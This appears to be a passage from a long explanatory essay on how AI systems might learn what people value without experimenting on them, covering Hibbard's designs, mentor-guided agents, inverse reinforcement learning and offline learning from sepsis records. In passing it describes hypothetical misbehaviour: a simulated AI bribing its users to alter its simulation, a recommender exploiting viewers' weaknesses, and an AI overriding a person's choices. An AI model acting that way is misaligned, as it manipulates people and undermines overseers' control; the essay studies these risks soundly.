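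The surrogates must also be safe before the observing agent has learned what people value, which brings back part of the chicken-and-egg problem. Hibbard answers that a system that knows only one person can't threaten humanity the way a powerful AI with a model of all society could. This is a reasonable answer about catastrophes but a weaker one about everyday harm, because a companion chatbot can ignore a lonely user for a day without knowing anything about society.

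What the observing agent can learn depends on what the surrogates try. If they wrote to every lonely person, as the volunteers might have done, the agent couldn't learn from the history how lonely people fare without messages. Under Equation 6, it would choose the shortest of the programs that fit the history equally well, which might not be the true one. The surrogates could withhold some messages at random, but that would be a trial.

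As a safety measure, each surrogate deals with one person, so the history contains no cases of a single AI influencing a whole city at once, for example by persuading everybody to move their savings. The acting agent could do this, but it would have to rely on a model that learned from one-to-one conversations. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model learned from and those in which it is used.

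The definition also doesn't stop the acting agent from testing people once it takes over. The agent still benefits from information, so it might probe them as Dragan's car probed other drivers. The only protection is that the modelled people can give low ratings to futures in which an AI experiments on them. This might be enough if the model accurately predicts how much they would mind.

The computation is finite but too large to carry out in practice. A table that stores 125 characters of text, at 8 bits each, takes at least 1,000 bits, so the search in Hibbard's proof would cover more than 10^301 programs. Hibbard acknowledges that nothing in this universe could compute his equations exactly, and suggests approximations such as sampling only some of the possible futures. But Proposition 2 is about an agent that computes equation 6, so someone would have to show separately that an approximation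 is equally harmless. Hibbard also does not prove, even in theory, that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour.

The observing agent could also be useful without an acting agent. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, another paper from 2012, Hibbard proposes running new AI designs inside the learned model, where they would act on modelled people. The designers could explore the simulated world, much as users explore Google Earth, and compute statistics about the modelled people's health or wealth. This would avoid testing dangerous designs on real people, although some philosophers worry that the modelled people could be harmed if the model is detailed enough.

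Hibbard requires each simulation to finish before anyone looks at it, and the AI inside gains nothing from events after the end. Otherwise the AI might try to bribe the users, for example by promising to work for them in the real world if they changed its simulation in its favour. The simulations show the future that the AI would try to bring about if the model were correct, though Hibbard doesn't claim that they would predict the future accurately. Designers could discover a badly chosen goal this way, but not the model's errors about people, because the simulated people would have the same errors.

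### Leaving exploration to a human mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who study idealised AI agents mathematically, let a single agent act from the start but leave its exploration to a mentor. Their paper with Elliot Catt, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explains why an agent shouldn't explore by itself. It considers agents that eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation they have reached, in any environment a computer could simulate.

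Such an agent must keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that trying something once more would bring the highest reward forever. So unless the world really does offer near-maximal rewards forever, any event that stays within the agent's reach will eventually happen. Cohen and his co-authors mainly have the agent's own destruction in mind, but the theorem covers any event, including serious harm to a person. (One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.)

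Their own agent, Mentee, usually takes the action it expects to be best. The more it expects to learn from watching its mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose instead. The mentor can be a human or a program that people already trust. The paper proves that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero over time, because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. It also proves that Mentee's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

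In a small test, agents looked for rewards on a ten-by-ten grid with traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps and did better than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee explores safely, but it can still cause a disaster when it wrongly believes that an action is the best one.

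*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) reduces this risk by making the agent pessimistic. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. It defers to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero. Like Mentee, it eventually matches or beats its mentor and almost stops deferring.

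The pessimistic agent also comes with a safety guarantee. Take an event E that has never happened in the agent's history. The probability that the agent will ever be the one to cause it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E).

Here μ_E is an imaginary world that is exactly like the real one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. w(μ_E) is the probability the agent assigned to this world at the start. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably keep μ_E among its models and avoid E. If w(μ_E) is one in a thousand, setting β to 0.99999 keeps the risk to 1%. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it beforehand, as long as E is simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

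The guarantee covers only the first time an event happens, which is a weakness for people who deal with such an agent. Once the agent or its mentor has upset one user with a joke, the event "a joke upsets a user" has already happened, and the theorem no longer protects the next user. We could choose a narrower event, such as "a joke upsets Ben", but the agent would probably start with a lower w(μ_E) for it, so β would have to be even closer to 1. The theorems also assume that the true world and the mentor's way of acting are among the possibilities the agent considers. They don't establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent.

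Still, a human mentor fits a ban on experiments better than Hibbard's surrogates do. A nurse acting as mentor can treat patients as she normally would. The agent decides only when to watch, so nobody gets a treatment the agent chose in order to learn from it. But the agent gets no evidence about treatments she would never use, and the theorems guarantee only that it will do as well as she does. Somebody also has to give the agent a reward that reflects how patients fared, which is the problem Hibbard tried to solve with his modelled ratings.

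### Hibbard's comparison with Russell

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for beneficial machines. A machine should have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences as well as possible, start out uncertain about those preferences, and ultimately learn about them from human behaviour. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard argued that his largely forgotten paper had proposed much the same. His agent maximises the ratings given by modelled people, knows nothing about those ratings until it has observed people, and learns from its interactions with people. Russell also suggested that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer, while in Hibbard's design, modelled people explore the futures.

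The resemblance is weakest on uncertainty. Russell recommends giving some probability to any logically possible preferences, and Hibbard replies that his agent does this through Bayesian reasoning. But under equation 6, the agent uses these probabilities to select one program and then ignores the others. Suppose the runner-up was almost as probable and implied that Ben would hate the weekly visits. The acting agent would not consider this until it next relearned its model, while a machine that considered both programs would have a reason to check with Ben first.

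Hibbard points out other weaknesses himself. He calls f a "hack", though he doubts there is a good theoretical answer to how an AI should combine different people's ratings. He also regrets that the 2012 paper didn't mention inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use people's behavior to infer what they want.

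## Inferring what people want from records of what they did

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program starts with people's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. The actions can come from records, so the method doesn't need experiments.

Russell, who helped to invent the method, described it in an essay for the website Edge. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning can infer that the owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself. Russell thought there was plenty of evidence, because most of what people have written or filmed shows what humans do and what other humans think of it. Readers of a novel about a man who gambles away his savings can usually tell whether he was wrong to do so. But Russell also conceded that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, which has turned out to be a serious problem for the method.

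### From choices to rewards

Many versions of the method assume that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes slip. A common formula for this is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ).

P(a | s) is the probability that a person in situation s takes action a. Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect from then on if they do, and σ sets how often they slip. The sum runs over every action a′ they could take. For any two actions, it follows that

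Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = σ · log(P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)).

If Ana drinks coffee on 75% of mornings and tea on 25%, and σ is 1, coffee is worth about 1.1 (log 3) more to her than tea. The program searches for the reward that best fits all the recorded choices together.

Economists separately developed almost the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application is by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

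The economists' version can also stand in for an experiment. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for records to show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used the choices Danes made under the high tax to estimate what they want from their cars, then simulated other tax rates. According to the simulation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the inferred preferences.

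### Three explanations of one habit

The formula above treats mistakes as random slips, but people also make the same mistake again and again. Suppose Maya buys cigarettes every morning. A program that uses the formula will conclude that she wants them, and records of more mornings will make it more confident.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) asks what a program could infer without assuming that people are roughly rational. The paper splits a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. Records show only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

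They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Here are three ways to explain Maya's habit:

| | What the two actions are worth to Maya | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Buying 1, not buying 0 | Takes the best action | Buys |
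| Anti-rational | Buying −1, not buying 0 | Takes the worst action | Buys |
| Indifferent | Both 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Buys |

To help Maya, an AI should bring her cigarettes if the first explanation is right and hide them if the second is. If the third is right, what the AI does makes no difference to her.

Nobody would take the anti-rational explanation seriously. Many people would also reject the rational one and say that Maya would rather quit but can't resist the craving. That explanation fits the records exactly as well as the other three.

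An AI that guesses wrong about what someone wants can do a lot of damage. Say the best possible outcome for Maya scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the AI achieves 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the best. If Maya actually wants the exact opposite, the same outcome scores 0.3, and the AI has fallen short by 0.7. The two shortfalls always add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that generalizes this result. It shows that whatever the AI does, some reward it can't rule out would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

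### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Hibbard's observing agent does the same by treating shorter programs as more plausible. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward.

Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any explanation that fits Maya's behaviour into a description of that behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does. All three explanations in the table are only slightly longer than that description. The indifferent one is the description plus a reward of zero. The rational one gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and the anti-rational one is the rational one with two minus signs added. If it takes a billion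 bits to describe everything Maya would do, each of these explanations might take a billion and a few hundred.

A sensible explanation probably needs many more bits, because it has to specify which of Maya's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgments. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human wants and errors would have to include thousands of details like this. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as an error.

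This last step is a conjecture, since nobody has written down a sensible explanation and measured it. But Mindermann and Armstrong prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds very little length to an explanation, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether Maya wants something or its opposite. The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, and it would be hard to talk about simplicity without some such assumption. The extended version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* sketches a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't help.

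All these explanations predict the same behaviour, so an AI could predict exactly what Maya will do in every situation and still be unable to infer what would be good for her.

### What experiments would add

Experiments do help with a different ambiguity, which arises even if people are perfectly rational. Suppose Ana takes the bus to the swimming pool every Saturday, swims and goes home. She might like swimming, or she might like only the bus ride. Let β = 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. If swimming is worth 10 to her, getting on the bus is worth 9. If the ride itself is worth 9 and swimming is worth nothing, getting on the bus is still worth 9, so she behaves the same way.

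More generally, a reward r leads to the same behaviour as any reward of the form

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s).

Here h assigns a number to each situation, and E[h(s′)] is its average value in the next situation. For Ana, h is 10 at the pool and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no analysis of the data can resolve this ambiguity, because the records would look identical under either reward.

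We could tell the two explanations of Ana's Saturdays apart if the bus started going to the dentist instead. She would stop taking it if she likes swimming, but keep taking it if she likes the ride. An experimenter could reroute the bus, while a system that may not experiment can wait for roadworks to change the route, which might take a long time. Rawat and Rust report a theorem by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two environments can be enough to recover their reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

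Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an experimenter could learn about someone's rewards by choosing the environments they act in. Adding the same amount to every reward, or doubling them all, never changes what anyone does, so the paper sets those differences aside. They show that an experimenter with complete control over the consequences of actions can learn everything else about the rewards to any desired precision.

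Their procedure first pairs up the possible outcomes and asks the person to choose one from each pair. The chosen outcomes are paired again until only the best is left, and a similar knockout finds the worst. The experimenter then asks the person to choose between each remaining outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst. If Ana is indifferent between an evening class and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the class is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter finds the point of indifference by halving the range of possible odds after each choice.

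With 1,000 outcomes, each of the two knockouts takes 10 experiments. Seven more are enough to determine every value to within 1% of the scale, which makes 27 in total. That is very few, but each experiment shows what the person would do in every situation of a made-up world, so it can include hundreds of choices. The procedure would also be monstrous to try on a real person, because she would have to repeatedly risk the worst thing that could happen to her.

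Amin and Singh themselves consider such an all-powerful experimenter unrealistic. They also simulated a weaker one who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With data from only one maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square by more than 5 points. They then had the program choose further mazes, each designed to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it could, and found this effective.

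But all these results assume that the person being watched chooses perfectly. Suppose the experimenter runs the knockout on the anti-rational Maya, who hates cigarettes and always takes the worst option. She picks cigarettes over an apple, as a rational smoker would, and all her later choices and gambles match the smoker's too. The experimenter would then get a very precise measure of how much she loves cigarettes, when in fact she hates them. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that their AI knows the person's behaviour perfectly from the start, which is more than any experiment on behaviour could provide. A ban on experiments therefore doesn't make this particular problem any harder for an AI, because experiments alone wouldn't have solved it.

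### Assumptions about how people err

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope a few simple ones would let a program learn the rest from data.

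One such assumption is that people give too little weight to the future. Suppose the pleasure of a cigarette is worth 3 to Maya and the later damage to her health is worth −5. If she weighed them equally, she would never smoke. But if she gives everything in the future half its proper weight, smoking now is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to her, so she buys cigarettes. When she considers ordering some for next week, the pleasure is also in the future, so she halves it too and gets 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. She declines the order, but next week she buys a packet anyway.

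A program that allows for this bias can detect it from records of both choices. Evans and colleagues have built programs that infer such biases together with people's preferences. But someone still has to decide that Maya's plan shows what she really wants and that the purchase is the lapse. She might instead plan badly because she forgets how much she enjoys smoking. The records fit both views, though the first seems much more plausible for cigarettes than it would for dessert.

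In some areas, what people want is obvious. Professional tennis players want to win, so Anderson and colleagues (2025), whom Rawat and Rust cite, could take the reward as given. They used the direction of players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

Elsewhere, the model of human error will always be partly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions, for several standard models, on how far people may depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong too. It also cites a study by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This suggests that a better psychology of mistakes would help even if it were incomplete. A program could also learn the model of error from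 data, but Shah and colleagues (2019) found this hard in practice.

### What people say, and what goes on in their heads

The obvious thing to do is ask Maya. If she says she wants to quit, most people would take her word for it.

But speaking is also behaviour, so a planner and a reward have to explain her words too. The anti-rational Maya would say the opposite of whatever served her interests. To use Maya's answer, a program has to assume that she mostly means what she says, which is much safer than assuming that she never makes mistakes at the tobacco counter. Hibbard's design also depends on this assumption, because his acting agent takes the ratings of modelled people at face value.

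The assumption has exceptions. In the discussion below his post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) imagines someone forced at gunpoint to say they are perfectly happy. A program that treats people as fully rational would infer that this person enjoys being threatened. Russell takes a more moderate view of statements. He told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, that what we ask for is evidence of what we really want, but not "ground truth".

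Evidence could also come from inside a person's head. The extended version of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper describes Alice, who matches Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, have guessed from his confident manner that she will probably lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Each motive involves a different calculation. Someone who could read that calculation, and tell which parts of it stood for the cards and which for Bob, would know what she wanted. Nobody can do this with human brains yet. In practice we would watch what Alice did when she already knew Bob's hand, but as Mindermann and Armstrong note, we would then be relying on our usual assumptions about people.

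### Partial answers

Researchers have recently studied how much a program can still learn under weaker assumptions. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. What a program can infer from such a person's choices depends on how that person learns.

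If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, a program can learn which kind of film they like best by guessing that it is the kind they chose last. But no program can be sure of learning how much they like the other kinds. If we instead assume that the viewer's choices settle into the pattern given by the formula for random slips, a program that knows how often they slip can estimate the value of every kind of film from how often they choose it. The slips are useful because if a viewer only watched thrillers, the program couldn't tell whether they preferred comedy to horror.

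A program can also do without a detailed model of people's errors if someone tells it how large those errors might be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect people, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour, and finds the rewards under which all of them stay within their limits. A tight enough limit would rule out the anti-rational Maya, who does as badly as possible by her own standards. A reward of zero always remains possible, though, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Someone also has to supply the limits, which are again an assumption about how rational people are.

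A program can answer some questions without finding the right reward. Rawat and Rust point to results by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that certain predictions are the same for every reward that fits the records. For example, if Ana's bus fare rises by an amount worth 2 to her, getting on the bus is worth 7, whether she likes the ride or the pool. So a program could predict how she would respond to the fare without knowing why she takes the bus, but it couldn't predict whether she would be pleased if the city built a pool next to her house.

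### Learning people's weaknesses

A program that learns how people err can also use this against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated video service. Each day, it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five numbers describe how a video compares with the user's real preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five describe tricks that work on the user, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

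exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. But only the preferences affect how much good the video does. Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0.

A system given both users' preferences and their weaknesses, and designed to get as many videos watched as possible, got about 77% of its videos watched. Its users' average reward was about −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got about 46% of its videos watched, but its users' average reward was about +3. Of two other systems that each started with half the information, the one given preferences did less harm at first than the one given weaknesses, but both got closer to the fully informed system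 as they collected data on what users did.

These figures come from an invented formula, so they don't measure how much harm real services do. In the model, the harm also depends on the system's goal, because a system that served its users would gain nothing by exploiting their weaknesses. But the simulation does show why withholding information about people's weaknesses protects them only temporarily. A system rewarded for views will learn what works on people by tracking what they watch.

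Even a system that is trying to help might take control of a person's choices. Mindermann and Armstrong point out in the extended version of their paper that an AI can gain by doing this when it maximises an irrational person's reward. If it is sure that Maya wants to quit, making smoking impossible for her could be better by her own standards. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet account for self-determination, and Maya would presumably complain about losing it.

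Gorman and Armstrong recommend that an AI learn people's values directly, instead of first learning their biases and then inferring their values from their behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier theorem, since an AI that observes only behaviour needs some account of people's errors to find their values. To follow the recommendation, the AI would need another source of information about values, most likely people's answers to questions. An AI could also use what it learns about people's errors to help or harm them. Once a shopping app has learned that Maya turns down cigarettes a week ahead but buys them on the spot, it could offer to take her whole order in advance, or it could show her an advert for cigarettes as she walks past the shop.

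## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Nearly everyone who enters intensive care with a dangerous infection wants to survive. An AI system that helps treat them mainly has to find out which treatments keep people alive, rather than infer what they want from their habits, as it would with Maya and her cigarettes. Doctors usually use trials to find out which treatments work, but several research groups have tried to learn this from hospital records, without giving any patient a treatment that a computer chose.

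### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors give sepsis patients fluids through a drip and often vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Too much of either can do harm, and nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses. They developed it on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals.

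The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. A clustering program used 48 variables from each step, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to sort patients into 750 states. In each state, the AI Clinician picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions. It gets a reward of 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with no rewards at earlier steps.

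The researchers used the Boston records to count how often each action led from one state to another. They then calculated which action in each state gave the highest expected reward. Under the resulting policy, or rule for choosing actions, patients would have received less fluid on average than the doctors gave them. At the 128 other hospitals, patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time under the policy, instead of 17%.

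The researchers estimated the value of the AI's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' at 56.9. On this scale, 84.5 implies that fewer than one patient in ten would die, while about one in six of the real patients died in hospital. The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the AI would have recommended.

### Grading a policy that nobody has followed

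The value of the doctors' policy is easy to estimate, because the records show what happened to their patients. But the AI Clinician's policy had never been used to treat anyone, so the researchers had to estimate its value from patients treated under a different policy. This is called off-policy evaluation.

A common method is importance weighting, also called importance sampling. It gives more weight to the patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

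V = (1/N) · Σ wₙ · Rₙ, where wₙ = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the reward for patient n, and wₙ is that patient's weight, which is a product over all the decisions in the patient's record. For each decision, π_e(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action in that state, and π_b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the doctors would.

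Suppose there is only one decision, and doctors give a high dose to a quarter of similar patients. We can evaluate a policy that always gives the high dose by counting each patient who got that dose as four patients and ignoring everyone else. This works well with thousands of patients, as long as the state includes everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

It works much less well for a long series of decisions. Suppose each patient's treatment involves 20 decisions, and at each one the doctors choose the new policy's action half the time. About one record in a million (2²⁰) will match the policy throughout, so the chance of finding even one match among 17,083 patients is under 2%. A matching patient would have a weight of about a million, and the formula would estimate the policy's value at about 6,100 if the patient lived and −6,100 if the patient died, although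 the true value must lie between −100 and 100.

The AI Clinician's creators used a weighted version of the method, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. In the example, this brings the estimate back to 100 or −100, but the estimate is still based on one patient. They also evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time, so that no record has a weight of exactly zero. This helps less than it seems to, because if the 1% is spread over 24 other actions, a single disagreement can cut a record's weight by a factor of a thousand.

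Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy on sepsis patients from the same Boston database and looked for matches among 3,855 others. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, since a short stay leaves fewer chances for the doctors and the policy to disagree. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

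In the same study, one version of the method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the doctors' decisions. Only patients who received neither could match that policy, and doctors withhold both mainly from people who aren't very sick. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's creators, co-wrote the study, which appeared a few months before their system.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter and colleagues pointed out that the no-drug policy usually beat the doctors in the AI Clinician's evaluation too. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug policy had been evaluated only on the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias couldn't explain the AI's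 score, because the AI gives more vasopressors than the doctors. That is a fair answer about this bias, but the patients whose treatment matched the AI's choices could be unusual in other ways. And since the method can rank giving no drugs above the doctors' treatment, it provides only weak evidence when it ranks the AI above the doctors.

The finding that patients did best when their doctors agreed with the AI is weaker still. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses for their own policy, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave treatment. All three graphs were U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap was smallest. Most doses a policy could recommend were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a big gap mostly meant that the patient had received a lot of the drug, usually because they were very sick.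 Researchers still report this kind of agreement. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* describes a system for deciding when to start the vasopressor vasopressin, and cites lower mortality among patients whose care matched its advice.

### Treatments that are rare in the records

Learning from a fixed set of records, without trying anything new, is called offline reinforcement learning. Its main danger is that a treatment can look excellent because hardly anyone has received it. Suppose that 1,000 similar patients got the usual dose and 700 survived, while three got an unusual dose and all survived. A program that picks the dose with the highest survival rate will recommend the unusual one. But even if the two doses are equally good, all three patients who get the unusual dose will survive about a third of the time.

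A system that could experiment would soon correct this mistake by giving the unusual dose to more people, but an offline system can't run that test. Gottesman and colleagues saw this problem in their learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no very sick patients who had gone untreated, so they couldn't show that leaving such patients untreated would be worse.

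The usual remedy, called pessimism, is to lower the estimates for rare actions. A simple version subtracts 1/√n from an action's average, where n is the number of patients who received it. The usual dose then scores 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67, and the unusual one scores 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Conservative Q-learning, a popular method, similarly lowers its estimates for actions with too little evidence in the records.

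This scoring also makes the system miss good treatments that doctors rarely try. Even if the unusual dose really saved 90% of patients, it would score only 0.42 with three patients treated and all three surviving. It would overtake the usual dose if 18 of 20 patients survived, but the system is not allowed to give it to 17 more people to find out. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit. They advise researchers to consider only actions with enough data, and hope that AI can help doctors do consistently what the best doctors already do on good days.

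The AI Clinician used a cruder safeguard, ignoring transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the training records. Its critics still worried about unfamiliar treatment, such as vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. So most of the recommendations weren't new, but in the other 237 states doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time. A series of individually familiar doses can also add up to a course of treatment that nobody has received.

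Komorowski and colleagues replied that doctors disagree about when to start vasopressors, and that treating only the patients doctors already treat would assume the doctors are right. They cited a randomised trial, published after their paper, in which starting vasopressors earlier brought shock under control in more patients. That trial supports the general idea of starting early, but it didn't test the AI's choice of patients or doses.

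### What the doctors knew

Hidden confounders can bias all of these estimates, as with Facebook's advertising records. A doctor may give a higher dose because a patient looks grey or confused, without recording either observation. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to ask clinicians whether the records include everything that guides their treatment decisions.

Grouping the records into a few hundred states can also hide information that the hospital did record. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering program. The policies learned from the new groupings agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%. So a patient's recommended treatment could depend on an arbitrary choice in how the patients were grouped.

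Measuring uncertainty doesn't remove this problem. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a system that classified 69.9% of doctors' recorded actions as suboptimal, with 99% confidence. That confidence accounts only for uncertainty the model can estimate from its data, which excludes the possibility that a doctor chose a dose for a reason that was never recorded.

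### How the choice of reward changes the answer

Jeter and colleagues also questioned the AI Clinician's reward, ninety-day survival, because it comes long after most of the decisions. They suggested shorter-term goals, such as keeping blood pressure above a recommended level. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improve a short-term measurement sometimes reduce long-term survival. This is a good reason to reward survival, but doing so makes the policy harder to evaluate, because a single outcome is the only measure of a whole series of decisions.

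A much larger recent study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), tested how much the reward affects the result. It used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to learn which drugs to give against blood clots, trying five families of algorithms and 14 rewards. Each patient's treatment involved just two decisions, but importance weighting still left an effective sample of only 0.21% of the group, which would be about 94 patients.

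Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, in which a separate model predicts how patients would fare under a given policy. This method doesn't need whole records to match, but the model must be right about treatments that few patients received. The study also checked the common shortcut of using the learning algorithm's own estimate of how good its policy is. The algorithm's estimates of the improvement over doctors were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. An algorithm's own ratings are a poor way to judge its policy because it picks the treatments it rates most highly, including some that it overrates.

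With a typical reward, based mainly on patients' disability after three months, the AI's policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors'. Adding a penalty for getting worse in the first three days raised this advantage to 0.0101, equivalent to only about 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6. The advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.0002), and a standard sensitivity test suggested that only a very strong hidden confounder could explain it.

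Rhee then subtracted from each patient's result the result a model predicted from their condition on arrival, so the reward now measured whether patients did better or worse than expected. The advantage fell to 0.0025, indistinguishable from zero. Rhee argues that the original reward mostly reflected how sick patients had been at the start, and that the evaluation wrongly counted some of this as an effect of treatment.

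In theory, subtracting the prediction should change the doctors' score and the AI's score by the same amount, because a patient's condition on arrival is the same whoever treats them. The AI's advantage shrank instead, which suggests that much of it came from errors in learning or evaluation. Rhee's study is a single-author preprint covering one country's registry, so other groups need to check the result. But it is a reason to distrust small improvements that appear under only one choice of reward.

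### From records to patients

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and said it needed testing on current patients. Good results on past records may not carry over to a hospital. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) mentions a kidney injury alert that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

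Developers can reduce this risk by introducing a policy in stages, and the AI Clinician has gone through some of them. Its first safety checks used hospital records. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* reports that experts defined four hazards in sepsis treatment, and that the AI recommended fewer hazardous decisions than human doctors made in three of the four matching scenarios. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, the team also wrote safety rules with intensive care experts and changed the reward during training to make the system safer.

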